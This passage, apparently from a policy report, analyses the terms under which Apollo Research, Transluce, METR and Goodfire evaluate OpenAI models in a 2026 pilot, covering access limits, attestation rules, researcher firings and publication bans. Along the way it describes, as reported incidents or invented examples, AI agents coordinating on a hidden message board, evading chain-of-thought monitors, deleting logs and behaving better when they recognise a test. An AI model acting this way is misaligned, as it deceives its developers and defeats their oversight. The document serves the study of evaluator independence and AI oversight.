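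This reverses the default for documents, where Apollo can publish what it learns unless OpenAI asks it to remove something. Apollo can't publish anything from a conversation until OpenAI attests to it, and Apollo's summary mentions no limit on OpenAI's reasons for declining. OpenAI could apparently refuse to attest to a true statement because it was embarrassing.

Some rule of this kind is defensible. Engineers misremember, exaggerate and pass on rumours, and an evaluator who published gossip as fact would mislead the public. Once OpenAI has attested to something, it also can't dismiss it later as one employee's mistake. But OpenAI will presumably choose the wording it attests to, which may be narrower than what the employee said. Apollo also mentions no deadline for an answer. If OpenAI were still looking into the matter when the report was due, Apollo would have to decide whether that counted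 as declining.

### Who may talk to whom

Apollo can talk freely only with employees whom OpenAI has approved in advance, or "whitelisted". If any other employee approaches the evaluators, the evaluators must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive, according to NPR. That might mean asking permission or only giving notice, but either way OpenAI would probably find out who wanted to talk.

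Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale told NPR that only two of the four evaluators seemed to have any permission to talk to employees. She thinks such interviews are important because employees "help you find your blind spots". The agents' improvised message board is an example. An evaluator would have had no particular reason to ask about it, so someone on the team that noticed it would have had to bring it up. Under the present rules, OpenAI would first have had to approve that person or be told about the contact.

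Von Arx also objected to the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack. She mocked the use of "employee" for someone who has no Slack and can discuss company information only with approved coworkers. Slack messages would be useful partly because staff wrote them as events happened, without an evaluator in mind. They could also help Apollo establish a finding independently. If an engineer says that her team switched something off in August, a message from August recording this is much better evidence than her memory.

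OpenAI could reasonably object that Slack also contains legal advice, commercial plans and people's private troubles, which would be hard to separate from the safety discussions. That is a good argument against opening all of Slack to outsiders, but a weaker one against letting them search a few channels where staff discuss monitoring or training incidents.

In its reply to NPR, OpenAI said that evaluators can ask to talk to employees who are not yet on the list, and that it has a process for providing statements about things they learn informally. The first point helps if Apollo already knows whom it needs. It does much less for the problem Von Arx described, since Apollo can't request an interview with someone whose name and knowledge it has never heard of. (Nightingale researchers have since said that the access limits could keep Apollo from reaching a definitive finding, EconoTimes reports.)

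### One remark, three outcomes

An invented example shows what the rule does to a piece of information. Imagine that an approved engineer tells one of Apollo's evaluators:

> We turned the monitor off on the overnight agents for about two weeks. It was slowing everything down.

The remark bears on two of Apollo's claims, that models have not attempted subversion during internal use and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. If OpenAI attests to the gap, the public might read this:

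> OpenAI has attested that its chain-of-thought monitor did not run on one group of internal agents for 13 days. We cannot say whether those agents attempted subversion in that period.

Readers learn the main fact, that the monitor was off for 13 days, though they have to take OpenAI's word for it. A company is unlikely to invent its own lapse, so the bigger worry is that it might understate one. OpenAI attested only to the gap, so readers don't learn why the monitor was off. The reason matters because a crash would call for better software, while a decision to trade monitoring for speed would raise questions about how the company is run.

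Apollo might instead find the gap for itself, and write:

> OpenAI's records show 2,600 sessions by one group of internal agents over 13 days. We found no monitor output for any of them, although the monitor scored the same agents' sessions before and after. We cannot say whether the agents attempted subversion in that period.

This is the best of the three results for readers because they see the evidence as well as the conclusion. The engineer's remark doesn't appear, but Apollo learned from it where to look, and that may be the most valuable help an employee can give an evaluator. However, this only works if OpenAI has agreed to share the records, and they may not show that anyone switched the monitor off on purpose.

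If OpenAI declines and Apollo can't find proof, the report might contain only this:

> An OpenAI employee gave us information about the monitoring of internal agents. OpenAI declined to attest to it, and we could not confirm it independently. We therefore cannot conclude that monitors covered all internal use.

A reader couldn't tell from this whether the monitor was off for two weeks or two minutes, or whether the engineer was wrong. OpenAI might have declined because it checked and found that the remark was false, so a refusal doesn't confirm what the employee said. Apollo could help by publishing the number of attestations it requested and received. If OpenAI attested to 19 statements and declined only the one about monitoring, readers would have some reason to be suspicious.

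It's also unclear how much Apollo may explain. If it wrote that it could not vouch for the overnight agents during two weeks in August, most readers would guess what the engineer had said, but if it wrote only that its conclusions were "limited", they would learn almost nothing. According to Apollo's summary, it may explain the effect of a refusal but must not publish the information. The summary doesn't settle what happens when these two rules conflict.

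The rule could also expose the engineer, because Apollo has to tell OpenAI at least roughly what it heard when it requests an attestation. Perhaps five people on the approved list know about the overnight agents, and a manager could probably work out which of them had talked. Apollo can avoid this by finding its own proof, but an engineer can't know before talking whether it will.

### The firings of October 2026

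Employees had a recent reason to worry about this. Around the start of October, about six weeks before it announced the pilot, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. The Wall Street Journal first reported the firings on 1 October, saying the three were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026).

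All three had done work closely related to what the embedded evaluators are now studying. Korbak was the technical point of contact for METR when OpenAI brought it in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Balesni also worked on that investigation and had been a founding member of Apollo Research in 2023. Wang had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases.

OpenAI first said that the fired safety researchers had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, reports that the company also told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct that included several violations. The company gave no specifics and did not link the firings to METR or to the Hugging Face attack. On 9 October, OpenAI posted on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling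 sensitive information", and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", as quoted in ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

The researchers dispute this. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, not in writing, that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni said the company told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations", according to *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, a commentary by Koch, Alex Turner and Amber Scorah (2026). Wang said the reason OpenAI gave her was that she had accessed an executive's email.

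The day before OpenAI's post, Korbak, Wang and Balesni had published *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a four-page letter to the Safety and Security Committee and two other bodies that advise on or oversee OpenAI's work. In it, they say they do not believe they ever dealt with outside parties beyond the mandates of their jobs. Balesni had been working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning monitorable. They write that he did so in discussion with board members and senior executives, and removed sensitive details from materials before sharing them. Wang had been given access to the executive's inbox for recruiting, and the IT department had failed to remove that access when she asked. When she opened a sensitive email by accident, she told the executive within minutes.

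In the letter, the three also deny leaking material for an article in The Information about the monitorability of OpenAI's Astra model. They mention a rumour about a shared board-level memo and say nobody at OpenAI had raised it with them.

The main disagreement is over how clear the rules were. OpenAI calls its policies clear, whereas the researchers say that the Hugging Face investigation was without precedent and that "internal policies were being developed in real time". Both could be partly right if OpenAI had a plain rule against sharing certain material but no settled procedure for an investigation in which outsiders needed to see a lot of it. Nobody outside the company can judge, because OpenAI has not said what each of the three did or which policy that broke. It may have good reasons, such as their privacy or the risk of a lawsuit. The researchers have an obvious interest in how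 people see their conduct.

### What former OpenAI researchers wanted

Mowshowitz reports that former OpenAI safety researchers find the November conditions unacceptable. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote their letter more than five weeks before OpenAI announced those conditions, so the letter was not a response to them, but its requests can be compared with them. The three asked OpenAI to keep Altman's promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators. They feared OpenAI would use their dismissals to justify ending its work with METR, or to give outside auditors "much more limited access and scope".

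The first fear did not come true, since METR is one of the four evaluators. The second seems more accurate. Transluce says its access is "not comparable" to employee-like access, and OpenAI employees don't normally need the company's approval to talk to a colleague. This doesn't show that the firings caused the restrictions, since OpenAI might have wanted the same ones anyway to protect its secrets.

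Korbak and colleagues also asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. The approved list partly does this by making clear who may talk to Apollo and that other employees shouldn't do so privately. But Korbak was METR's official contact and, by his account, still lost his job over how he talked to them. Employees on the list may therefore still be worried if they don't know what they can safely say.

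### When employees are afraid to speak

According to the letter, the firings have made its writers' former colleagues afraid to speak. That is second-hand evidence from people with a grievance, and no survey of OpenAI's staff has tested it. The letter also mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition in favour of pacing AI development, so many employees have been willing to put their names to a safety concern. Still, signing a petition with hundreds of colleagues is much safer than being one of five people who could have told Apollo about a monitor. The fear is plausible even if OpenAI had good grounds for all three dismissals, because employees who don't know what the three did can't be sure how to avoid doing the same.

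OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) forbids retaliation against staff who raise concerns, and the company introduced an anonymous hotline in 2024, according to its note on the policy. But reports of potential violations go to OpenAI's own compliance, legal, employee relations and security teams. The policy also recognises a right to make disclosures to government agencies, but Apollo isn't one. Under the heading of business records, the policy lists "using non-approved communication channels" as an example of misconduct. OpenAI may have had other situations in mind, but a cautious employee could easily read this as a warning against messaging an evaluator privately.

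Apollo's right to report a declined attestation does little about this, because it applies only after somebody has spoken. It discourages OpenAI from suppressing a remark that Apollo has heard. If the engineer decides to keep quiet about the overnight agents, Apollo has nothing to ask OpenAI to attest to, and Apollo's report won't show that anything is missing.

An example with invented numbers shows how fear and the approved list can combine. Suppose ten employees know about a gap in monitoring, and each independently has a 20% chance of mentioning it to an evaluator. The chance that at least one mentions it is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If only two of the ten are on the approved list and the rest stay away, that chance falls to 36%. If fear also cuts each person's chance from 20% to 2%, it falls to about 4%. With all ten free to talk but equally afraid, it would be 18%. Wider access to staff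 would therefore help even where employees are afraid, but much less than where they feel safe.

Two changes would help more than the right to report refusals. OpenAI could promise in writing not to punish employees for what they tell evaluators in good faith, and it could let Apollo hear from unapproved staff without passing on their names. Apollo could then use what they said as a lead, and the attestation rule would still keep unproven remarks out of its report. OpenAI would have to accept some risk that staff would reveal secrets unrelated to safety, but Apollo's duty of confidentiality should limit the damage.

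Even under the present terms, Apollo could probably publish how many unapproved employees approached it and how many still wanted to talk after it had told OpenAI. If several lost interest at that point, that would be some evidence that the rule was discouraging people. If nobody approached Apollo, the figure would be harder to interpret, because employees would stay away whether they had nothing to report or were too frightened to report something.

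## The December 2026 dispute over Apollo's access

Apollo disclosed the restrictions on its conversations with employees soon after OpenAI announced the pilot. In early December its head of research, Alex Meinke, made a more basic complaint, about how much of OpenAI's work his team would get to examine. He wrote on social media that OpenAI had interpreted "the full scope of our assessment" as "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that the company was disappointed by an "attempt to influence decision making" before the two sides had finished talking.

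### How the dispute developed

Most of the public information about this exchange comes from two short news reports. EconoTimes published the first at 21:19 UTC on Friday 4 December, so Meinke made his statement less than three weeks after the announcement. The next day, Faisal reported Chen's reply and wrote that the talks were continuing.

The first report, in EconoTimes, misdescribes the pilot as a test of whether models might act against users. Apollo is studying whether they subvert their developers. The article also conflates two complaints that Apollo made at different times. Apollo first complained about the pilot's terms, which it accepted even though it said they fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. In December, Meinke complained that OpenAI had read the assignment very narrowly. He says Apollo is getting less than the limited access it agreed to, so OpenAI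 can't answer him by pointing out that Apollo knew its access would be limited.

Chen's wording suggests that Apollo did not yet have all of its initial access when he wrote, and that OpenAI was still deciding what to provide. This is a little surprising, since Mowshowitz says OpenAI signed agreements with all four evaluators on 16 November. The agreement with Apollo most likely left some details of its scope for later. OpenAI included a section on "scoping and iteration" in its November protocols, and said in the same announcement that it had only "preliminarily agreed" to one of METR's two assessments. An agreement that loose could lead each side to believe in good faith that the other was changing the terms.

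### What OpenAI promised and what Apollo described

Altman pledged "employee-like access" in September without published terms, and others soon gave their own interpretations. GovAI wrote on 21 September that evaluators would have such access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documentation. On 30 September, Apollo Research described the companies' commitment as covering training, evaluation and deployment. The table compares these broad readings with Meinke's description and with OpenAI's November list for the first stage of Apollo's work, as quoted by Mowshowitz.

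| Area | September pledge, as GovAI and Apollo read it | November list for the first stage | Meinke's description, read literally |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | No limit mentioned | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | One model |
| Training | Training in general | Relevant training data and records of training interventions | One part of that model's training |
| Testing | Evaluation in general | Evaluation results, with tools and computing power for Apollo's own tests | Unclear, and at most one model |
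| Internal use | Deployment in general | Monitoring systems and flagged behaviour | None |
| Staff | Staff in general | Researchers who can give context | Not mentioned |

The words "selected" and "relevant" gave OpenAI a lot of freedom to choose what to hand over, and Apollo presumably understood that. But OpenAI promised both public and unreleased models, which meant at least two models. If Meinke's description is accurate, OpenAI was offering less than it had announced.

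Chen might answer that Meinke had mistaken the first stage for the whole assessment. OpenAI divided Apollo's work into two stages, and concentrating on training first would be sensible because one of Apollo's two reports is about training incentives. This would explain why Meinke wrote about the "full scope" and Chen about "initial access". But it wouldn't fully answer the complaint, because the November list was explicitly for the first stage, and OpenAI kept to that list only if the initial access was wider than Meinke said. Chen may have meant this, but in the words Faisal quotes he did not say how many models or which records OpenAI intended to include.

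### What Apollo could still test

If Meinke's description is literally correct and the access never improves, Apollo could directly test only one of the four claims, that training did not incentivise subversion. The tasks and graders it was allowed to see might be enough to refute that claim for that model, but not to confirm it.

The value of this test also depends on what Meinke meant by a "part". If he meant a group of tasks, Apollo could check what those tasks reward but might not be able to trace a habit the model had learned from other tasks. If he meant a stretch of time, Apollo would have trouble with anything that happened before it. For example, if the model tried to evade its monitor in 4% of test sessions at both the first and last checkpoints Apollo received, Apollo could reasonably conclude that this stretch of training had not made the model worse, but it would not know what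 had caused the behavior.

Apollo could test whether strong evaluations elicit subversion from this one model, if OpenAI considers such tests in scope. It could also test OpenAI's public models, but it does not need six people inside the company to do that. Neither kind of test would cover the other unreleased models that OpenAI may be using for its own work.

Apollo would be able to test only part of the claim about detection. It could read the model's reasoning from the part of training it was given and test how well a monitor catches subversion there. It couldn't check whether the same monitor runs on agents doing OpenAI's everyday work, and gaps in monitoring coverage were one of the failures that contributed to the Hugging Face attack.

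Apollo could not test the claim about internal use at all, because the claim concerns what models did when OpenAI's staff used them, and training records only show what a model did during training. Apollo would have to leave the question open.

OpenAI could also close the gap between claims and access by narrowing the claims. Its first assessment with METR is also limited to a single training run, but that is less of a problem for METR because the question is about misbehaviour in that run, and METR can set its own priorities within it and sample checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. Apollo could similarly agree to test only whether one part of one model's training rewarded subversion.

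This would be an honest claim, and Apollo could probably test it well. But OpenAI told the public in November that Apollo would assess four much broader claims, and that the first assessments would complement OpenAI's own safety cases. If the assessment covers less than that, OpenAI should say so, and it shouldn't cite Apollo's work in a safety case as support for claims that Apollo never tested.

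### Nightingale's objection and OpenAI's defence

Nightingale, the research group founded by Sydney Von Arx, sided with Apollo in a memo that Faisal quotes. Its researchers wrote that OpenAI was offering Apollo less access than it had announced in November, and that even the announced access had fallen short of Altman's pledge. They also wrote that the access "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

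The claim that Apollo's access is insufficient is stronger than the claim that OpenAI broke its promises, because it doesn't depend on who promised what. Apollo can't assess internal use without records of it, whatever other access OpenAI provides. Judging whether OpenAI broke its promises requires knowing what access it is offering, and Nightingale is not one of the four evaluators. Its researchers may have learned about the access from Apollo, in which case their memo doesn't independently confirm Meinke's account.

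OpenAI told NPR in November that its relationships with the evaluators will deepen "over time". There is a good case for trying out the secure workspace and the rules on a few records first, because OpenAI can't make outsiders forget an unreleased model or a training method once they have seen it.

Apollo has only four months. If those months began on 16 November, about 15% of the time had passed by the evening of 4 December. Apollo would struggle to make much use of records that arrived in late February, and "over time" could easily mean in a later pilot. OpenAI would be easier to believe if it published a schedule, for instance one promising Apollo a second model and the first records of internal use by early January.

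On 28 November, about a week before the two news reports, Mowshowitz wrote that people should be happy the programme was happening at all, with credible partners and valuable investigations, when nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. He wrote that they should also make clear that it did not meet Altman's commitment. He hoped OpenAI would use the pilot as a bridge to something better.

OpenAI gave Apollo access voluntarily, which is to its credit but also explains Apollo's weak position. A company that volunteers access can usually reduce it, and the evaluator can then do little except negotiate, complain or leave. Still, Meinke's willingness to complain about OpenAI supports Mowshowitz's view that the company chose credible partners.

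Chen's objection to public pressure deserves some weight too. If every disagreement about scope ends up on social media, companies will be more guarded with their evaluators, and those that haven't yet let any in may decide not to. Apollo may also have had private options left, since OpenAI's protocols include a dispute procedure. Neither news report mentions whether Apollo had tried it.

On the other hand, OpenAI had already told the public what Apollo would see, so if Apollo believed this description no longer matched the pilot, its silence would have helped to mislead people. A complaint after the four months ended would also have come too late to get Apollo more records. If Meinke's account was accurate, he had the better reasons.

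Besides Apollo's two reports, the dispute could affect OpenAI's case against publicly led oversight of AI. According to Faisal, the company has resisted such oversight on the grounds that the US government lacks the expertise and capacity to evaluate frontier models. It has argued that the industry can keep itself safe by hosting organisations like Apollo, and Faisal expects lawmakers to grow more sceptical of this if the evaluators can't get the access OpenAI promised them. When Axios asked OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, about Meinke's comments, she replied that the company had "walked the walk" on safety, but she did not specify what Apollo may examine.

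One dispute in the first weeks of a first pilot is not strong evidence that voluntary evaluation can't work. Auditors and their clients in other industries also argue about scope. But Apollo can't demand the missing records, as a government inspector with legal powers could.

### What the public learned

Meinke's statement is the kind of disclosure that Apollo Research's right to meta-transparency seems designed to protect, but neither news report says that he was relying on that right. Chen's displeasure doesn't show whether the agreement allowed the statement, since he could have disliked it either way.

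Whatever Meinke was relying on, the timing was useful because the public heard about a possible limit roughly three months before the pilot's likely end, while OpenAI could still change its mind. If Apollo had saved the complaint for its reports, readers would probably have learned of it in the spring at the earliest, and by then Apollo could only have explained why its conclusions were thin.

But outsiders couldn't check either man's account, because neither organisation had published the agreement. They had only a few sentences from each man, and Apollo wants more access while OpenAI wants to look open. Both men also left out the most important details. Meinke didn't say which model or which part of its training he meant, perhaps because he wasn't allowed to, and Chen said Meinke had described the access wrongly but didn't describe it himself.

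The two organisations could settle much of this without giving away any secrets. They might publish a joint statement like this invented one:

> In the first stage, Apollo may examine two models, one of them unreleased. For the unreleased model, it may see the tasks and graders from the last phase of reinforcement learning. It may see monitor alerts for both models, but no other records of internal use. OpenAI will decide on further access by 15 January.

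A competitor would learn very little from this, and readers could compare it line by line with the November list. It would also give Apollo a date to hold OpenAI to. Without something like it, the safest conclusion is that OpenAI was offering Apollo less than Apollo had expected. Chen's quoted reply doesn't contradict that, but it leaves real doubt about whether the access was ever as narrow as Meinke said.

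## What Transluce, METR and Goodfire may publish

Outsiders couldn't settle the argument over Apollo's access because neither side had published the agreement. Transluce has been more open about its terms. In an announcement dated 13 November, three days before OpenAI's, it listed what it would see, who would pay for what and what it could not publish. METR's and Goodfire's terms are much less clear, and some of the most important are unknown.

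### Transluce's assignment

Transluce will examine OpenAI's tests more than its models. It will review alignment evaluations that OpenAI uses in post-training, the later stage of training in which a developer shapes how a model behaves. These evaluations test for deception, manipulation and reward hacking (exploiting a flaw in the scoring to get a high score without doing the task). If a deception test catches only outright lies, a model that misleads people by leaving things out will pass it, and OpenAI may wrongly conclude that the model is honest.

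The work starts in early December and lasts six weeks, so it should end around mid-January. According to Transluce, its staff will get access to a handful of models, including at least one that is internal-only, and may read the raw chains of thought. They can review selected evaluations, many transcripts from earlier training and evaluation runs, and documents from OpenAI's safety cases. They may also run some of Transluce's tools and tests on the models.

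These materials complement each other. Transluce can run both OpenAI's test and its own on a model to see whether the results agree, then search the transcripts for deception that OpenAI's test didn't flag. The safety case documents should show how heavily OpenAI relies on each test, and a weak test is a much bigger problem if a safety case depends on it. However, Transluce doesn't explain who selects the evaluations. If OpenAI picks its best ones, readers will learn little about the others from a favourable report.

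Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI beyond its working costs. This removes one reason to be lenient with the company, though Transluce still needs OpenAI's goodwill for the larger assessment planned for early 2027.

OpenAI must also approve each person Transluce sends, and can screen them for problems with security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. These are normal checks to make before an outsider sees an unreleased model, but "confidentiality" can be interpreted broadly. OpenAI could presumably use it to reject any of the three safety researchers it fired in October, if Transluce hired one, even though few outsiders would know better where to look for problems. Transluce doesn't say whether it would publicly disclose a rejection.

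### The ban on internal-only results

Transluce has editorial control over its report, so the conclusions should be its own. The only limits are that OpenAI has the right to request redactions and that Transluce may not publish results related to internal-only models. All the information Transluce makes public will come from assessments of released models.

Transluce can report a problem it finds in a released model. If it also finds the problem in an internal-only model, it can report it only for the released one. If it finds a problem only in an internal-only model, it can't include that finding in the public report, however serious the problem is. OpenAI doesn't need to request a redaction or give a reason. The ban also covers favorable findings, so Transluce couldn't report that an internal-only model was unusually honest.

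The Hugging Face attack gives some idea of what the public might not learn under the ban. The trouble began with models in training, weeks before the attack. If an evaluator on Transluce's terms had found the agents' message board in May, it could have told OpenAI and the Safety and Security Committee, but it could not have published the finding while those models were internal-only. Transluce's assignment is different, and it might never find anything similar, but OpenAI says its first assessments focus on the same kind of model.

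The ban could also distort what Transluce reports about the tests. For example, a deception test might flag 2% of a released model's answers, while Transluce finds deception in 3% of transcripts of the model's ordinary work, so the test seems fairly accurate. On an internal-only model, the test might again flag 2% while the transcripts show deception in 20%, because the newer model recognises the test and behaves better while taking it. The ban would let Transluce publish only the figures for the released model. Those figures would be correct, but readers would trust a test that Transluce knew had failed on a newer model.

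Transluce has some protection against this because it can say publicly if OpenAI's restrictions "meaningfully impacted" its conclusions. It mentions this right in connection with redactions, but the wording seems broad enough to cover the ban too. Using the right might reveal the result, though. If Transluce announced that the ban had affected its view of the deception test, many readers would guess that an internal-only model had done badly, and OpenAI could object that the announcement was itself a result about the model.

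A safer approach would be to restrict every conclusion to the released models, whatever Transluce found in the others. It could write that the test worked on three named models and that readers should not assume it works on newer ones. It would have to include this warning for every test, even those that worked on the internal-only model, because otherwise readers could infer from the warning that a test had failed. This would keep readers from trusting a test too much, but they still wouldn't learn that it had failed.

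It is also unclear how long the ban lasts. If OpenAI releases the internal-only model in February, Transluce might then be free to publish its January results. But Transluce writes of assessments "conducted on released models", which could mean that a model must already be released when Transluce tests it. On that reading, Transluce would have to test the model again after its release, and the public version might behave differently from the one it tested in January. Results about a model that OpenAI never releases would stay private on either reading.

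OpenAI has a reasonable case for some secrecy here. Even a failure rate can tell competitors something about an unreleased model, and without the ban the company might have refused to include such a model at all. Access to one can still improve the public report. If Transluce notices a new kind of deception in the internal-only model, it can look for the same thing in the released ones and publish whatever it finds there. (A strict lawyer might argue that even this is "related to" the internal-only model, since that's where the idea came from.)

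Still, the ban reduces the advantage of being embedded. Outside researchers can already test OpenAI's released models, though without seeing raw chains of thought. Transluce's main contribution for the public can be its view of OpenAI's internal tests and records, and of how well they work on models that people can already use. Apollo mentions no such ban in its summary of its own terms, although it will also examine unreleased models. It may be free to publish results about them, subject to redactions, or it may have left the restriction out of a short thread.

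### What Transluce will report about its access

Transluce can ask for more access during its work, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce has committed to publicly reporting what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. It will also document its working conditions in the final report, using the AEF-1 standard.

Transluce's promise is narrower than Apollo's right to meta-transparency, which covers the conditions of Apollo's work in general and lets it report a declined attestation. Transluce may also have few attestations to request, since the list of what it may see doesn't include conversations with employees. But its promise is more useful to readers in one respect, because it commits Transluce to describing a particular set of limits, while Apollo only has the right to describe its own. If Transluce's report mentions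 no declined requests, readers who trust Transluce to keep its word can infer that there weren't any. They can't be as sure about Apollo, which could use its right selectively, though that would be out of character given how publicly it has already complained.

A list of requests also has gaps. It leaves out anything Transluce never thought to ask for, and perhaps anything it asked about casually and dropped when someone at OpenAI looked doubtful. Transluce could capture those casual questions by treating them as requests. A request that OpenAI approves in the fifth week of a six-week pilot would also count as approved, even if Transluce had no time left to use what it received. Adding dates to the list would easily fix this by showing when each approval came.

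The redaction rule might also apply to the list, because the name of an internal test is non-public information. But a sentence like "We asked for a second set of deception tests and OpenAI declined" would reveal very little, and OpenAI would look foolish if it tried to remove it.

Transluce presents the pilot as only a first step and writes that embedded assessments "cannot supplant" other forms of public transparency and oversight. It plans to continue fully public research alongside them.

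### METR's search through one training run

METR's assignment is broader than Transluce's in that it covers any kind of misaligned behaviour, but narrower in that it covers only OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. OpenAI's description of the assignment, which Mowshowitz quotes, includes failures that the company's existing tests and monitors may have missed.

Choosing the run by size stops OpenAI from picking the one that makes it look best. Within that run, METR can follow its own leads through the checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records. If METR noticed the model deleting log files in a few attempts, for instance, it could search for more cases, check earlier checkpoints to see when the behavior began, and design an experiment to elicit it.

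Tomek Korbak, who was OpenAI's contact for METR before the company fired him, objected to the whole programme soon after it was announced. NPR reports that he wrote that embedded auditing would work only if auditors had employee-level access "as opposed to being hired to do a specific job". METR's freedom to follow its own leads partly meets this objection, but it applies only within the run. If a lead pointed to another model, or to a decision by the people in charge of training, METR would have to ask OpenAI to widen the assignment.

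METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* suggests what METR would want to learn. It recommends that an alignment assessment look at a developer's internal incidents and at whether training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. Training can do this if a developer penalises a model whenever a monitor catches it cheating. The model might stop cheating, or it might learn to cheat in ways the monitor doesn't notice, and the number of alerts would fall in both cases. METR could try to work out which had happened by comparing checkpoints from before and after the fall.

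OpenAI has also preliminarily agreed to let METR assess its systems for monitoring models.

As of 6 December 2026, METR was not known to have described its publication rights in this pilot. The newest entries on its *Updates* page are from 5 November, before the announcement. OpenAI told NPR in general terms that the evaluators will be able to publish their findings after the company redacts confidential information. So METR can probably publish something, but it's unclear whether that means a full report, when it would appear, or whether METR could explain what OpenAI had removed.

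METR's recent work shows how much such terms can vary. According to its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could disclose whether Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended significantly on the redacted material. OpenAI, by contrast, could veto METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol. METR describes the right it had at Anthropic as part of its own approach to transparency, so it presumably asked OpenAI for a similar one, though that doesn't show that OpenAI agreed.

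The most important unknown is whether METR is under the same ban as Transluce. OpenAI hasn't identified the model that its largest run produced. If that model is still internal-only and the ban applies, METR might have no results to publish until OpenAI releases it, because everything in METR's assignment comes from that run. Transluce could still publish results on released models. Readers therefore can't assume that Transluce's terms, the most detailed of the four, would affect METR as mildly as they affect Transluce.

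METR is in a good position to refuse bad terms, at least financially. It accepts no compensation for its model evaluations and risk assessments, though companies including OpenAI provide access to models and free use of them. In August it reported raising around $71 million in commitments over the previous six months. But if it lost OpenAI as a partner, it would lose access to training records that only OpenAI has.

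### Goodfire's work for OpenAI's researchers

Goodfire will embed interpretability researchers at OpenAI to study models with Goodfire's own platform. OpenAI describes the main objective as "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment", and its own researchers are the primary audience. The only commitment to the public is that Goodfire will "publish learnings and findings" while the work goes on.

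That promise to publish is loose. OpenAI doesn't commit Goodfire to a final report, to answering particular questions or to publishing results that reflect badly on the models. Goodfire could keep the promise with a few technical articles about methods that worked. For example, if it found a pattern inside a model that appeared whenever the model treated a task as a possible test, an article on how to detect such patterns would count as a finding. It would count even if it left out how often the pattern appeared in OpenAI's latest training run, which the public would most want to know.

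Goodfire also has a commercial reason to publish its successes, because they show that its platform works. The articles could still be good science, but they would be a poor basis for judging OpenAI's safety, because readers wouldn't know what Goodfire had looked for and failed to find, or what it had found but didn't publish.

Another difference is that Goodfire's work includes "debugging". If Goodfire helps OpenAI fix a training run and later assesses the same run, it will be judging its own work. Accountants have long had rules against auditing books they helped to prepare. In the short description attached to its announcement, OpenAI nevertheless includes Goodfire among the organisations it has brought in to "independently evaluate" its models and safeguards. It would be more accurate to call Goodfire a technical partner that also publishes.

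Some people will still consider this the most useful of the four projects. A researcher who spots a bad behavior during training and helps remove it may reduce the danger more than a critical report published months later. Working for the developer also avoids many of the disputes over access and redaction, since the main readers already have the confidential information. Mowshowitz has doubts about the arrangement but is happy that OpenAI is getting extra help with interpretability. Goodfire reportedly refused a takeover by OpenAI, which suggests that it wants to remain a separate company, even if it isn't acting as a public watchdog here.

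OpenAI's November protocols include a section on conflict disclosures and "cool off periods", which are probably waiting times before people can move between certain jobs. Such rules would be especially relevant to Goodfire. It is unknown whether OpenAI is paying Goodfire, how long its staff will stay, or whether it could tell the public if OpenAI blocked it from publishing a finding.

### The four evaluators' terms

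The table compares these terms with Apollo's. "Unknown" means that no public statement of a term was known on 6 December 2026, so the evaluator may well have agreed to one privately. According to NPR, OpenAI's general rule is that evaluators can publish after the company redacts confidential information.

| | Apollo Research | Transluce | METR | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Subject** | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers and whether anyone could detect it | OpenAI's own post-training alignment evaluations | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run; a second assessment, of monitoring, is preliminary | The internal workings of models, to monitor, debug and align training |
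| **Duration** | Four months | Six weeks from early December | Unknown | Unknown |
| **Payment from OpenAI** | Unknown | None, but OpenAI covers computing, equipment and workspace | None under METR's general policy; no statement specific to this pilot | Unknown |
| **Public output** | Two reports | One report, with results on released models only | Findings under OpenAI's general rule; form and date unknown | "Learnings and findings" during the collaboration; no final report promised |
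| **Company restrictions** | Redaction of confidential information; employees' statements need attestation or independent proof | Redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models; OpenAI approves staff | Redaction under the general rule; others unknown | Redaction under the general rule; others unknown |
| **Right to describe limits** | Yes, including the effect of redactions and declined attestations | Yes, including declined access requests and restrictions that affected its conclusions | Unknown | Unknown |

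## How earlier evaluator reports described their own limits

The rights that Apollo and Transluce negotiated have precedents. Evaluators publicly described the limits of their work before OpenAI embedded any of them, sometimes in a footnote and once in a table of evidence they could not discuss. How much readers learned depended largely on the evaluator's contract and on whether the evaluator or the company wrote the published account.

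### OpenAI's earlier terms

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its agreements with organisations that tested its models before release. Testers could use their results for non-commercial research and publication with OpenAI's approval, and OpenAI said it reviewed their texts for confidentiality and factual accuracy. Checking facts is reasonable, but it gives a company more room to dispute a conclusion than a confidentiality check would.

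The agreements defined confidential information broadly. It included unreleased models, everything they produced, and a tester's own findings from using them. The terms of the agreement were also confidential, so on a literal reading a tester needed permission to explain what it had agreed to. Under one excerpt, the duty of secrecy ended after two years, except for trade secrets, but by then few people would still be using the model tested.

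Some results stayed restricted even after OpenAI released a model. Under one excerpt, testers could publish results from the version OpenAI had made generally available, but needed approval to publish results from other versions. A finding from a checkpoint tested a week before launch could therefore stay secret. Transluce's ban on internal-only results may work the same way.

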